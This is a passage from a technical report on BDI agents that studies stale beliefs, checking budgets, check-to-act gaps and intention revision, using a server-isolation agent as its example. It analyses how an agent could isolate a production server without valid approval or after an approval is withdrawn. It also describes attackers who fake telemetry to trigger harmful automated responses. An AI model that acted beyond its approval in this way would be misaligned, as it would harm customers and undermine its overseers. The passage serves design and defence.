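- *Update:* the agent learns that somebody has removed the banana, if there was one. The basket now contains an apple or nothing.

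The agent updates its beliefs by changing each state it considered possible just enough to make the new fact true, and keeping all the results. The state "banana" becomes "empty", and the state "apple" stays the same.

For R1, the choice can determine whether a server is protected. Suppose the server agent knows that either db-6 or db-7 serves customers, but not which. If an engineer corrects the inventory because db-6 was never a production server, db-7 must be one. If db-6 has just gone out of service instead, db-7 may be either a production server or a spare. An agent that mistakes the correction for a change won't conclude that db-7 is a production server. If it also treats whatever it doesn't believe as false, it may isolate db-7 without approval.

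Minimal change works badly when a message is vague. Suppose the agent believes that db-6 is the production server, and then receives a message that after a restart it is "db-6 or db-7". Under one of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, a message that already follows from the agent's beliefs changes nothing, so the agent goes on believing that it is db-6. With other methods, the agent first forgets everything it believed about the facts in the message and then adds the message, which leaves it properly uncertain. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues say that these methods make the agent forget too much.

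A sensor reading usually doesn't include its cause, so the agent may have to infer one. In another of their examples, an agent goes to sleep believing that the lawn is dry and wakes to find it wet. It revises that belief, infers that it rained, and then updates its beliefs about other things rain affects, such as whether the road is wet. Similarly, a server agent that sees db-4's customer traffic drop to zero should consider whether another server has taken over, because R1 would then protect that server.

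Adding times to beliefs avoids part of the problem. "The manager approved the isolation of db-4 at 14:03" never goes out of date, whereas "the isolation of db-4 is approved" does. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues credit Friedman and Halpern with the general point that revision can work in a changing world as long as the truth of the statements being revised doesn't change.

### How quickly a belief goes stale

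A stale belief was correct when the agent formed it but no longer matches the world. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, calculate the chance of this by treating a fact as a switch that flips away from its recorded value at rate λ and flips back at rate μ. If *q* is the chance that the belief is wrong, then

dq/dt = λ(1 − q) − μq

Here λ(1 − q) is the rate at which correct beliefs go wrong, and μq is the rate at which wrong ones become right again because the fact has changed back. If the agent has just checked the fact, *q* starts at zero, and after a time *t* it is

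q(t) = (λ/(λ + μ)) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t))

Suppose db-9 is a spare server that takes over customer traffic when another server is overloaded. It is idle for 50 minutes on average before taking over (λ = 0.02 per minute) and hands the traffic back after 12.5 minutes on average (μ = 0.08 per minute). The agent has just confirmed that db-9 is not in production, so R1 doesn't apply to it.

| Time since the check | Chance that db-9 is now in production |
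|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 13% |
| several hours | 20% |

The chance levels off at 20% because db-9 spends a fifth of its time in production. A formula that ignored db-9's moves back out of production would give 18% after 10 minutes and eventually approach 100%.

A plan often depends on several beliefs. If three beliefs each have an 8% chance of being stale and change independently, the chance that at least one is stale is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. If a single network fault would change all three together, the chance is still 8%.

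The rates will probably have to come from the company's logs, which will mostly describe ordinary days. During a leak, engineers move customers between servers and change firewall settings, so facts change faster than the logged rates just when the agent is deciding whether to isolate something.

### Choosing what to check

The agent could recheck every belief before every step, but checks take time away from its work. ERRAND, the system that gives the paper its name, works with a budget, such as 12 checking actions per 100 steps, and spends it as follows:

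1. It collects free evidence. Whenever a task happens to bring the agent into contact with a fact, ERRAND compares the fact with the record.
2. For every other candidate, it calculates what a check is worth: the smaller of *q* × ℓ and (1 − *q*) × *g*. Here ℓ is the loss from using a stale belief, and *g* is the benefit the agent gives up if it stops using a belief that is still correct.
3. It multiplies this by how often the agent uses the belief and how long the answer is likely to stay useful, applies a discount for distance, and divides by the number of actions the check takes.
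4. It makes the check with the highest result, but only if this exceeds the current "wage", a price per action that rises when the budget is tight.

The formula in step 2 gives zero if the belief is certainly right or certainly wrong, since a check would change nothing. Suppose that wrongly isolating db-9 causes a loss of 90 and wrongly leaving it alone causes a loss of 10. A check is most valuable when *q* is 10%, because the expected losses from isolating db-9 (0.1 × 90) and leaving it alone (0.9 × 10) are then both 9. With the rates above, db-9 reaches this point about 7 minutes after the last check.

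When a check shows that a fact has changed, ERRAND records the new value and keeps the old one in case the fact changes back.

Wu, Ding and Huang tested this on a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated world where paths close and prices move without notice. The agent started with 26 correct facts and worked for 2,000 steps. Without any checks, it succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that used a fact that still held and 6.3% of those that used one that had changed. With a limit of 12 checking actions per 100 steps, the policies compared like this:

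| Policy | Success (%) | Steps spent on checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no checks | 51.1 | 0 |
| hide stale facts, knowing exactly which they are | 53.8 | 0 |
| random checks | 60.8 | 10.6 |
| checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4 | 10.8 |
| check the most doubtful fact whenever the limit allows | 61.9 | 12.1 |
| ERRAND | 71.9 | 10.9 |

Without a limit, ERRAND still used only 11.0% of its steps for checks and scored 71.4%. Always checking the most doubtful fact used 70.7% of steps and scored 67.4%. Hiding stale facts barely helped, even when it was known exactly which facts were stale, because an agent that no longer believes the old price still has to find out the new one.

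Good estimates of staleness mattered more than any other part of the design. When Wu, Ding and Huang replaced them with uncalibrated ones, success fell by 13 percentage points. In a separate test, when the real rates of change departed from published estimates of how long facts last, success fell from 68.3% to 46.7% for a schedule that relied on those estimates. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

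The experiment measured completed tasks, however, not broken rules. ERRAND also prioritises beliefs that the agent uses often, whereas the server agent may need to know db-9's role only once a year, in an emergency. The company could give such beliefs a very large ℓ, but it would be safer to require a check before any isolation and not count that check against the budget.

### The age of a belief when the agent acts

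Even a belief that the agent refreshes constantly has some age by the time the agent acts on it. For the server agent, the worst case adds up like this:

| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| wait between two readings | 30 |
| transmission | 5 |
| reasoning | 2 |
| time from the command to its first effect | 8 |
| **total** | **45** |

An isolation can therefore take effect based on a reading that is 45 seconds old. There is a 1.4% chance that db-9 has gone into production in that time. One lost message adds 30 seconds and raises the chance to 2.3%.

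The total is a worst case only if each delay has an upper limit, and the delay from reasoning often has none. According to *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022), common BDI platforms can schedule a task for a certain time but don't take time into account when making decisions, so an overloaded agent may respond late. A leak that sets off hundreds of alerts could cause such an overload.

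Traldi and colleagues borrow their remedy from real-time operating systems. As in N-2APL, the agent uses deadlines, priorities and expected durations to test whether a new plan fits alongside those already running, but it also accounts for its limited computing power. If the plan doesn't fit, the agent deliberates again.

Their agent also tests its beliefs more often than the basic BDI loop does. It tests an action's preconditions immediately before the action and its context condition throughout, and it aborts the plan if either fails. If db-4 becomes unreachable halfway through an isolation, the agent can respond during the step. (Whether it should then give up the whole intention is a separate question.)

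Planning is the weak point because, when the library has no suitable plan, the agent calls an external planner and its main loop doesn't read the sensors again until the planner has finished. If the planning problem is hard, the agent's beliefs can become outdated in the meantime. *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023) reduces the wait by letting a robot start on part of a plan while it computes the rest. This suits a robot that has to keep moving, but an agent that starts before its plan is complete can't have checked the remaining part against its rules.

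Another option is to keep urgent reactions away from the BDI reasoner. *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes drones whose BDI layer runs on a cycle of 1 to 10 seconds with limited deliberation. Faster layers below it handle coordination (0.1 to 1 second) and reflexes (10 to 50 milliseconds), so a drone about to hit a tree doesn't have to wait for the BDI layer. The design also requires the drones' beliefs to stay within a set distance of the true state. It is only theoretical so far, and it would still need sensors good enough to meet that requirement.

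### Expiry, "unknown" and a last check

The simplest protection against stale beliefs is an expiry time. To keep the chance of a stale belief about db-9 below 5%, the agent would have to delete the belief just under 3 minutes after the last check. But 95% of the beliefs it deletes at that point are still correct, and it has to check them again or do without them.

Expiry can also make things worse. Deleting "db-4 is approved for isolation" is safe because it makes R1 stricter. But if the agent deletes "db-4 is a production server" and treats missing beliefs as false, R1 no longer applies to db-4. The engineer therefore has to check what the agent would be permitted to do if each belief were missing.

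A third value, "unknown", solves this by separating what the agent believes to be false from what it doesn't know. For an isolation, R1 then gives:

| | Approved | Not approved | Approval unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production server** | allowed | forbidden | find out |
| **Not a production server** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Role unknown** | allowed | find out | find out |

This approach can delay the agent. If a network fault makes the inventory unavailable at 14:10 and the agent has no approval, it can't tell whether it may isolate db-4. It has to keep asking, and it may break R2 at 14:15. The company needs a default for when time runs out, and the cautious choice differs between the rules. Treating an unknown server as a production server leads at most to some needless requests for approval and some lost time. Treating every unknown state as a leak would make the agent respond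 to each broken sensor as if it were an attack.

Before an act that it can't undo, the agent can ask for a fresh reading. Reconnecting db-4, for example, is easy but won't restore the orders that customers lost. If the fresh reading is 5 seconds old when it arrives, its worst-case age when the act first takes effect is 15 seconds instead of 45, and the chance that db-9 has gone into production falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. Getting the reading uses a few seconds of R2's deadline and adds some load to the servers.

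A last check shortens the gap between checking and acting but doesn't close it. Security engineers call this flaw "time-of-check to time-of-use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the term to language-model agents, which read a state in one step and assume in the next that it hasn't changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the flaw in web-browsing agents to model reasoning that can take seconds or longer, and to the lack of any operation that checks and acts in one step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a combination of rewritten prompts, state monitoring and merged tools reduced such flaws only from 12% to 8% of executed runs.

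Databases can check and act in one step, using a write that goes through only if a condition holds at that moment. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several such conditions on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a role. In one case, an agent wants to put into use a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone adds an audit note to the record in the meantime, the record has changed but the operation is still safe, whereas it is unsafe if the validation fails.

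They deliberately made competing changes in the gap between check and write. An agent that checked first and then wrote separately made unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same as an agent that didn't check at all. With the condition inside the write, there were no unsafe writes in the main test, but the conditions differed in how much safe work they blocked:

| The write goes through only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Attempts completed safely |
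|---|---|---|
| nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| this record has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| the facts that make the write safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

Testing the facts themselves took 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 for testing whether the record had changed, so the extra time is negligible. The drawback is that someone has to list the right facts. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the listed facts didn't cover, the test missed all five.

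R1 is harder to protect in this way because the facts it depends on are in different systems. The approval may be in a chat system and the server's role in an inventory, while the network switch that isolates the server has neither. The company could store approvals in the system that controls the switch, so that an approval can't be withdrawn between the check and the isolation. Otherwise some gap remains between the two, even if a runtime monitor tests the approval's age.

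### Missing, contradictory and manipulated telemetry

If db-4 stops sending status messages, the agent can mistake the absence of leak reports for good news unless it checks for missing messages. After one or two missed messages, the agent should change its belief from "not leaking" to "unknown". It should also treat the silence as evidence of a possible intrusion, since an intruder who controls a server can switch off its reports.

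When readings contradict what the agent expects, it can weigh them instead of simply believing the latest. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the standard method, called filtering (in a different sense from discarding bad readings). The agent first predicts the effect of its action and then adjusts the prediction to fit the observation:

new belief in state s′ ∝ p(observation | s′) × Σ_s old belief in s × p(s′ | s, action)

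Suppose db-4 is online and an isolation command works 90% of the time. The agent sends the command, and a sensor that is right 95% of the time reports that db-4 is still online. The chance that the isolation failed is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 68%

A matching report from another sensor with the same accuracy raises this to 98% if the two sensors fail independently. A repeat report from the same sensor may add nothing. An agent that took the first report as fact would be wrong about one time in three.

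This calculation fails if an attacker manipulates the sensor, because the attacker then chooses when it is wrong. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) point out in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attackers can tamper with telemetry to make automated defences overreact and take a service down themselves. A faked leak could cause this to happen to db-4.

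Their design requires the agent to gather evidence before taking a disruptive action. One learned policy looks for threats while a more conservative one challenges it, and disagreement between them makes the system more likely to hand the decision to a person. On a recorded network dataset, the system caught 96.1% of attacks and raised false alarms in 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems.

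A false-alarm rate of 1.8% is high for an agent that is always on. If that rate applied to every 30-second reading, one healthy server would produce about 52 false alarms a day. Recorded attackers also don't adapt to the defence, so the figure doesn't measure how well the system would cope with an attacker who had studied it.

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) limit what the agent can do because an attacker may mislead it. A language model investigates the telemetry and writes a report in a fixed format. The system acts only if the report is complete and the requested action is on a short list. They also check whether the target appears in the telemetry that the agent saw, but so far only after the fact. In 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack, 13 reports led to a network block that contained the attack, the system rejected 4 as malformed, and 1 requested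 no action.

Those trials did not include manipulated telemetry, and the checks would not help the server agent much against a faked leak. Isolation would be on its list, and db-4 would appear in the telemetry because the attacker put it there. Human approval under R1 is a better defence, but only if the duty manager can look at something other than the same false readings. For example, the manager could ask the team that runs db-4 whether they have moved a backup, or look at the traffic counters on a network device that the attacker would have to break into separately.

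### Facts that no sensor measures

R1 protects servers that real customers depend on, but no instrument measures whether customers depend on a server. R2 covers customer data, but a sensor can measure only the volume and destination of encrypted outgoing traffic, not whether it contains customer data. The company has a few ways to deal with facts that its sensors can't measure.

A person can record some facts for the agent, as when a server's owner enters the server's role in the inventory. These records become outdated like any others, usually without anyone noticing, so each needs someone responsible for it and a date for its next review.

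It can use a substitute that a sensor does measure, chosen to err on the side of caution. A test for more than 100 current customer connections misses db-4 at night. A test for any customer connection in the past 30 days would catch it, but would also cause some needless requests for approval. It would still miss a server that customers need only for their annual accounts.

The company can also rewrite the rule. If R2 covered "any transfer of more than 5 megabytes a minute to an address not on the approved list", the agent could check every condition. But the rule would then test only the rate and destination of a transfer, so a thief could take the whole customer database at 4 megabytes a minute without triggering it.

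Whichever it chooses, the company will rely on something the agent can't confirm. Dennis and colleagues state such things as explicit assumptions. For example, their search robot will find a trapped person if its sensors are correct, its motors work and the person stays where they are. "Every production server is in the inventory" is an assumption of the same kind, and someone at the company should be responsible for keeping it true.

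## Revising intentions when beliefs or rules change

Suppose the duty manager approves the isolation of db-4 at 14:03 and withdraws the approval at 14:08, and the server agent records both messages correctly. The agent may still isolate the server at 14:09. An intention is a separate record of the steps the agent has yet to take, and a change in the belief store does not automatically change that record. The engineer has to make the agent revise its intentions when its beliefs change, and the company has to decide what happens to half-finished work.

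### Why a correct belief is not enough

BDI languages usually test a plan's context condition once, when the agent chooses the plan. The language in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* also gives each plan a goal condition, which the agent rechecks on every reasoning cycle. The agent checks the lowest plan in an intention's stack first, because dropping a goal there removes everything above it. A goal condition only tests whether the agent has finished, so the agent needs another test for whether it is still allowed to continue.

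An engineer could extend plan B, the plan for isolating a server, with a reaction to the withdrawal. In this language, a reaction's steps go on top of the plan's remaining steps and run first. If the reaction only sends the manager an acknowledgement, the agent will acknowledge the withdrawal and then still isolate db-4. To prevent this, the reaction has to explicitly block or remove the remaining steps.

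An approval's expiry is harder to detect because no message arrives and the agent's belief that "the manager approved this at 14:03" stays true. Nothing triggers the agent to react, so if the approval lasts ten minutes, the agent has to set a timer for 14:13 or check the approval's age before each step that depends on it.

Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, made this kind of connection automatic for agents that divide tasks into subtasks. In their example, a simulated fighter pilot tries to scare enemy planes away if its rules of engagement forbid deadly force. Otherwise it attacks offensively, or defensively if the enemy has more planes. The pilot counts the planes and stores the result. If an enemy plane then flees, the pilot may continue a defensive attack that its knowledge no longer supports.

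In Wray and Laird's design, each subtask has a growing list of the outside facts its reasoning has used. When any of these facts changes, the system deletes the whole subtask and the agent chooses again. An engineer could instead write a correction for every way a stored assumption might become outdated, but with over 450 subtasks this takes a lot of work and leaves gaps.

They compared this with an agent whose lists stayed fixed once a subtask had begun. Both agents built a tower from 981 starting arrangements of three blocks. The new agent made more decisions (an average of 141, compared with 87) because it often had to restart subtasks. It still used slightly less computing time (392 milliseconds, compared with 413) and needed 175 rules instead of 188. Only the agent moved the blocks, so the test measured the resources the mechanism needs, not how well it handles surprises.

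For R1, the list would have to contain a fact that changes, such as "an approval is in force now", not just the approval's time stamp.

### Three degrees of commitment

Rao and Georgeff distinguished three strategies for keeping or dropping an intention. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, summarise them. A *blindly committed* agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops a goal that it believes to be impossible, and an *open-minded* agent even drops one whose motivation no longer holds. In simplified notation, with U for "until":

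- blind: INTEND(φ) U BEL(φ)
- single-minded: INTEND(φ) U (BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is possible))
- open-minded: INTEND(φ) U (BEL(φ) or not GOAL(φ))

The air-traffic system OASIS was roughly single-minded about its landing order. If the server agent intends to isolate db-4, the strategies have these effects:

| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| a colleague has already isolated db-4 | drops it | drops it | drops it |
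| the network switch is dead | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| the company wants db-4 online to watch the intruder | keeps it | keeps it | drops it |
| the approval has lapsed | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

In the last row, isolation is still possible and the agent still has a reason for it, so the agent keeps the intention under every strategy. An organisation that wants R1 to apply to intentions already under way has to add the condition that the agent is still permitted to do what it intends.

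The agent should also drop no more than necessary. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent goes to buy a can of soda, but the shop has only water. The agent shouldn't give up on quenching its thirst, as an agent in the language AgentSpeak might, or wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. In their language, CANPLAN2, Goal(φ_s, P, φ_f) means "achieve φ_s by means of P, and fail if φ_f becomes true". The isolation goal could use "the approval is no longer in force" as φ_f. When the approval lapses, the agent gives up isolating db-4 but keeps the higher goal of stopping the leak.

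The engineer can instead make a valid approval a precondition of the isolating action. If the approval lapses, the plan is then blocked but does not end. A CANPLAN2 agent leaves a blocked plan only if it has another plan it can act on, and otherwise waits. This works well when the manager may soon renew the approval, but R2's 15 minutes keep running while the agent waits.

### How often to reconsider

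Reconsidering an intention takes time, since the agent has to generate its options again and may have to make a new plan. Researchers have studied this delay in Tileworld, a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably (Pollack and Ringuette, *Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990).

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version of the Tileworld testbed to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

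In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge later added an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. Their agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared at random. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 time steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and set the planning time to 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They ran each setting 25 times, for 15,000 steps per run, and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

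The adaptive agent keeps going if

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a cell ÷ expected number of new holes since it last deliberated

and otherwise deliberates again. For example, if its hole is 6 cells away and the average distance is 10, it continues when it expects one new hole (6 < 10) but reconsiders when it expects two (6 > 5).

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28, and worse above it. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it spent four steps planning for every step it moved. With this planning time, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

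Longer planning times also made the adaptive agent reconsider sooner, even though each reconsideration took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. The adaptive agent knew in advance how often holes appeared, an advantage that a server agent facing a new kind of attack would not have.

Tileworld has no rules to break, and an agent that walks to a vanished hole wastes only a few steps, whereas one step under a withdrawn approval can take customers offline. The company should therefore separate two tasks that are often combined as "reconsidering". The agent can check whether R1 still permits the next step before every restricted step, because the check takes only a few lookups. Reconsidering how to stop the leak takes much more computation, and the Tileworld results are a useful guide to how often the agent should do it.

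### A theory of which intentions to keep

When an agent does reconsider, it has to work out which of its intentions still fit together. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, treat this as a problem of keeping a database in order, following a proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. Their belief-intention database has two parts:

- **SB**, the *strong beliefs*, covers the world and the actions that are possible in it, whatever the agent decides to do.
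- **I**, the intentions, is a set of pairs (a, t), each meaning "do action a at time t". Two intentions cannot have the same time.

The agent also has *weak beliefs*, which follow from SB if it assumes it will carry out its intentions. If it intends to isolate db-4 at minute 7, "db-4 is offline at minute 8" is a weak belief. Separating the two kinds of belief avoids a puzzle by Drew McDermott, in which Dudley sees Nell tied to a railway track and plans to rescue her. He concludes that she will be safe, drops the plan because she no longer needs rescuing, and then has to start again. A server agent planning to stop a leak could repeatedly drop and remake its plan for the same reason.

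The database is *coherent* if the agent considers it possible to carry out all its intended actions with their preconditions holding. In symbols:

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ pre(a_t₁, a_t₁₊₁, …, a_tₙ)_t₁

Here pre(…) means that the preconditions for the whole sequence hold, and ◇₀ means "in some future possible from time 0". The sign ⋁ ("or") covers every way of filling the gaps between intended actions. If the only actions are *a* and *b*, and the agent intends *a* at time 1 and *b* at time 3, either action could fill time 2, so Cohere(I) = ◇₀(pre(a, a, b)₁ or pre(a, b, b)₁). The database is coherent as long as SB does not imply that Cohere(I) is false.

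In their running example, Bobby, a household robot, has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment but not for both, so it can coherently intend either purchase but not both. Bobby can intend to buy food without being sure it has the money, as long as it doesn't believe that it lacks the money. Similarly, the server agent may plan an isolation before it has checked that the switch works.

Now suppose the agent learns a fact φ and receives a new intention *i*. With ψ for its present strong beliefs, the revision is

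(ψ, I) ∗ (φ, i) = (ψ ∘ φ, I) ⊗ i

The agent first revises its beliefs (∘) under standard postulates for belief revision, without regard to its intentions, which rules out wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions (⊗). If ψ now stands for the revised beliefs and I′ for the resulting set of intentions, five postulates apply:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | the result is coherent | (ψ, I′) is coherent |
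| P2 | the new intention goes in if it is possible on its own | if (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′ |
| P3 | if everything fits, the agent keeps everything | if (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′ |
| P4 | the agent invents no further intentions | I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i} |
| P5 | the agent drops nothing unnecessarily | no larger set within I ∪ {i} that contains I′ is coherent |

The order in which news arrives can affect which intentions an agent keeps. For example, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also decides to see a film when it had planned to eat. If it handles both changes together, it keeps the dentist and adds the film. If it handles the new fact first, it may drop the dentist to keep the meal, then drop the meal for the film. An agent that reads telemetry one message at a time can lose intentions in the same way.

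The main result is a representation theorem. A revision method satisfies all the postulates exactly when it can be described by a plausibility ranking of possible situations (≤_ψ) and a selection function γ that chooses intentions.

- The new beliefs describe the most plausible situations in which φ is true: Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤_ψ).
- The new intentions are the ones that the function selects given those beliefs: I′ = γ_I(Mod(ψ′), i).

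An engineer can therefore build a method that satisfies the postulates by supplying a suitable ranking and selection function, and every such method has this form. The theorem does not identify a good selection function, but Van Zee and colleagues give one that keeps the new intention if possible and then adds the old ones in time order. If the server agent has scheduled a backup for minute 3 and an isolation for minute 7, and learns that it can't do both, this function keeps the backup, so the leak continues. The company could supply a function that favours R2 instead.

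P2 may also need changing. If a user asks the agent to patch db-4 at minute 7, the patch replaces the isolation as long as the patch is possible on its own. The theory assumes that something else has already decided to accept the request. In a company, that decision has to include checking the request against the rules.

### Adding rules to the coherence condition

A coherent set of intentions can still require a forbidden action. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank at time 1. The database is coherent, and its weak beliefs include the robbery, although Bobby never intended it.

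Van Zee and colleagues suggest adding a strong belief that Bobby will not rob a bank in any possible future. But they point out that belief revision can remove this belief, and that an action the agent must never take should be left out of its list of actions. Neither solution suits R1 well. The agent needs to be able to isolate servers, and R1 doesn't make unapproved isolation impossible. If the agent stored R1 as a belief about what can happen, evidence that someone had isolated a production server without approval could lead it to drop the rule.

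It is better to keep the rules in a third set, N, which belief revision can't touch. The theory's explicit time points help here. With one time step per minute and detection at minute 0, the illustrative rules become:

```
R1:  do(isolate)_t and production_t
        ->  approved_(t-10) or ... or approved_t        for every t
R2:  not leaking_1 or ... or not leaking_15
```

Here "approved" with a time means the manager gave an approval in that minute. The extended condition requires at least one future that SB does not rule out and in which the agent carries out all its intended actions, their preconditions hold, and no rule in N is broken. Bobby would then have to drop one of the purchases.

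This condition is suitable for planning but too weak for acting. At minute 2, the agent may plan an isolation for minute 7 because the manager might approve it by then. To carry it out at minute 7, the agent must believe that it has a valid approval. The test therefore changes from SB ⊬ ¬approved (the agent can't prove that there is no approval) to SB ⊢ approved (it can prove that there is one).

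Obligations cause two further problems. First, an agent with no intentions passes the test at minute 2 because it could still stop the leak later, so something other than the test must make it adopt a plan in time. Second, if the manager stays silent while blocking keeps failing, every remaining future breaks R1 or R2. Even an empty set of intentions is then incoherent, and no revision can satisfy P1. The company's priorities or exceptions must then resolve the conflict, for example by removing the lower-ranked rule from the test.

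### When an approval ends halfway

So far isolation has counted as a single act. Suppose instead that it has four steps of 30 seconds each, in an order that lets customers save their open orders first. The manager approved it at 14:03, and the agent starts at 14:11:30:

1. Stop new customers from connecting (done at 14:12:00).
2. Ask connected customers to save their orders, then disconnect them (14:12:30).
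3. Disconnect db-4 from its backup copy (14:13:00).
4. Close the network port, which ends the leak (14:13:30).

The approval lapses at 14:13:00, after step 3. The agent now has four options:

| The agent… | Customers | Leak | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | stay cut off | continues | kept | broken at 14:15 |
| finishes | stay cut off | ends at 14:13:30 | broken, if approval must cover every step | kept |
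| undoes steps 1 to 3 | return by 14:14:30 | continues | kept | broken at 14:15 |
| hands over to a person | stay cut off for now | continues for now | depends on the decision | kept if step 4 starts by 14:14:30 |

Stopping here combines the harm of isolation with the harm of the leak, even though it looks like the cautious choice. It also breaks R2 unless someone else stops the leak in the next two minutes. Undoing the isolation means reconnecting a production server, which may need a separate approval and doesn't bring back lost orders.

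The agent could have foreseen the expiry. Isolation takes 2 minutes, so the agent should have started by 14:11:00 or asked for a new approval first. When an approval expires, the manager hasn't changed her mind, and finishing 30 seconds late probably does what she wanted. But the agent can't foresee a withdrawal, and a manager who withdraws her approval at 14:12:50 may have just learned that the "leak" is a backup. The company could therefore rule that an approval in force at the start covers the whole isolation, for at most 2 minutes, unless the manager withdraws it.

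Handing the decision to a person works only if they can decide quickly. The message should include the completed steps, the fact that the leak is continuing, and one question: "Close the port, yes or no, by 14:14:30?" It also needs a default action in case nobody answers.

Wray and Laird discuss two similar difficulties with their automatic deletion of subtasks. Some sequences should not stop halfway, such as a missile launch for which the aircraft is already in position. Their remedy is to copy the facts that the sequence depends on into the agent's top-level task at the start and let the sequence read only the copies, so that later changes don't interrupt it. If the server agent copied an approval this way, the isolation would continue even if the approval expired or was withdrawn. An engineer who wants the manager to be able to stop the isolation has to let the sequence keep checking for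 withdrawals.

Wray and Laird call the other difficulty the "Wesson Oil" problem. A cook who has to rush a hurt child to hospital should turn off the stove before leaving. An agent that deletes an interrupted subtask also deletes the information stored with it, so it may lose the record that the stove is on. Wray and Laird keep such reminders in the top-level task, so that they survive the deletion and can trigger a clean-up. The server agent should likewise record "customers are cut off from db-4" outside the isolation intention. It should also check clean-up actions against the rules, since reconnecting a server that is still leaking would do more harm.

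A better plan would have fewer points at which stopping does harm. If the agent closed the port first, the leak would end after 30 seconds and an interruption would do less harm, but customers would lose their unsaved orders. An engineer can make this choice calmly in advance instead of leaving it to the agent at 14:13.

### When the rules change during operation

Suppose the company shortens R1's approval period from 10 minutes to 5, with effect from 14:10. The agent started a 2-minute isolation at 14:09 under the approval from 14:03. It was within the rules when it started, because the old rule made the approval valid until 14:13. Under the new rule the approval expired at 14:08, so at 14:10 the agent is halfway through the isolation without a valid approval.

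The agent doesn't have to recheck everything after each change. What it has to recheck depends on the kind of change:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| a stricter prohibition | intentions whose remaining steps could include the forbidden action or effect |
| a looser prohibition | goals that the agent suspended or gave up because of the old rule |
| a new duty or a shorter deadline | all intentions that compete with it for time or equipment |
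| a new definition, such as a wider meaning of "production server" | every rule that uses the term, and the intentions under those rules |
| a new order of priority | intentions for which the agent had to choose between two rules |

If an agent saves work by recording which rules it checked when it adopted each intention, the record has to include the rules that it found irrelevant. For example, R1 didn't apply to an intention to isolate db-9, a spare server, when the agent adopted it. If a new definition counts spare servers as production servers, R1 does apply, and the agent would miss this intention if it had recorded only the rules that applied at the time. A completely new rule appears in no record, so the agent has to search its intentions for the actions and effects named in the rule, including those inside sub-goals for which it has not yet chosen a plan.

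The company also has to decide whether the old rules still apply to commitments made before the change. If they do, the agent finishes isolating db-4 at 14:11 and nobody has to deal with a half-isolated server. This is reasonable when the change is administrative, for example if approvals must now come through a ticket system instead of the team chat. It would be a mistake if the company tightened R1 after an intruder took over the manager's account, because the approvals already given are the ones it would most want to cancel.

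A maintenance goal such as "keep the approval valid" may run for months, so a company that lets old commitments keep their old rules should set a date on which this ends. Each rule needs a version number and a starting time, and each intention should record the version it follows. Otherwise, nobody reviewing the isolation can tell whether the agent broke a rule.

When there are several agents, the change doesn't reach them all at once. Suppose the server agent delegates isolations to a network agent, and each fetches the rules every 30 seconds, with up to 5 seconds for transmission. One may apply the new R1 while the other still applies the old one for up to 35 seconds, or 65 if a message is lost. Announcing the change at least 65 seconds before it takes effect prevents this mismatch if no more than one message in a row is lost and the agents' clocks agree. The network agent can also refuse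 any task that carries an outdated rule version.

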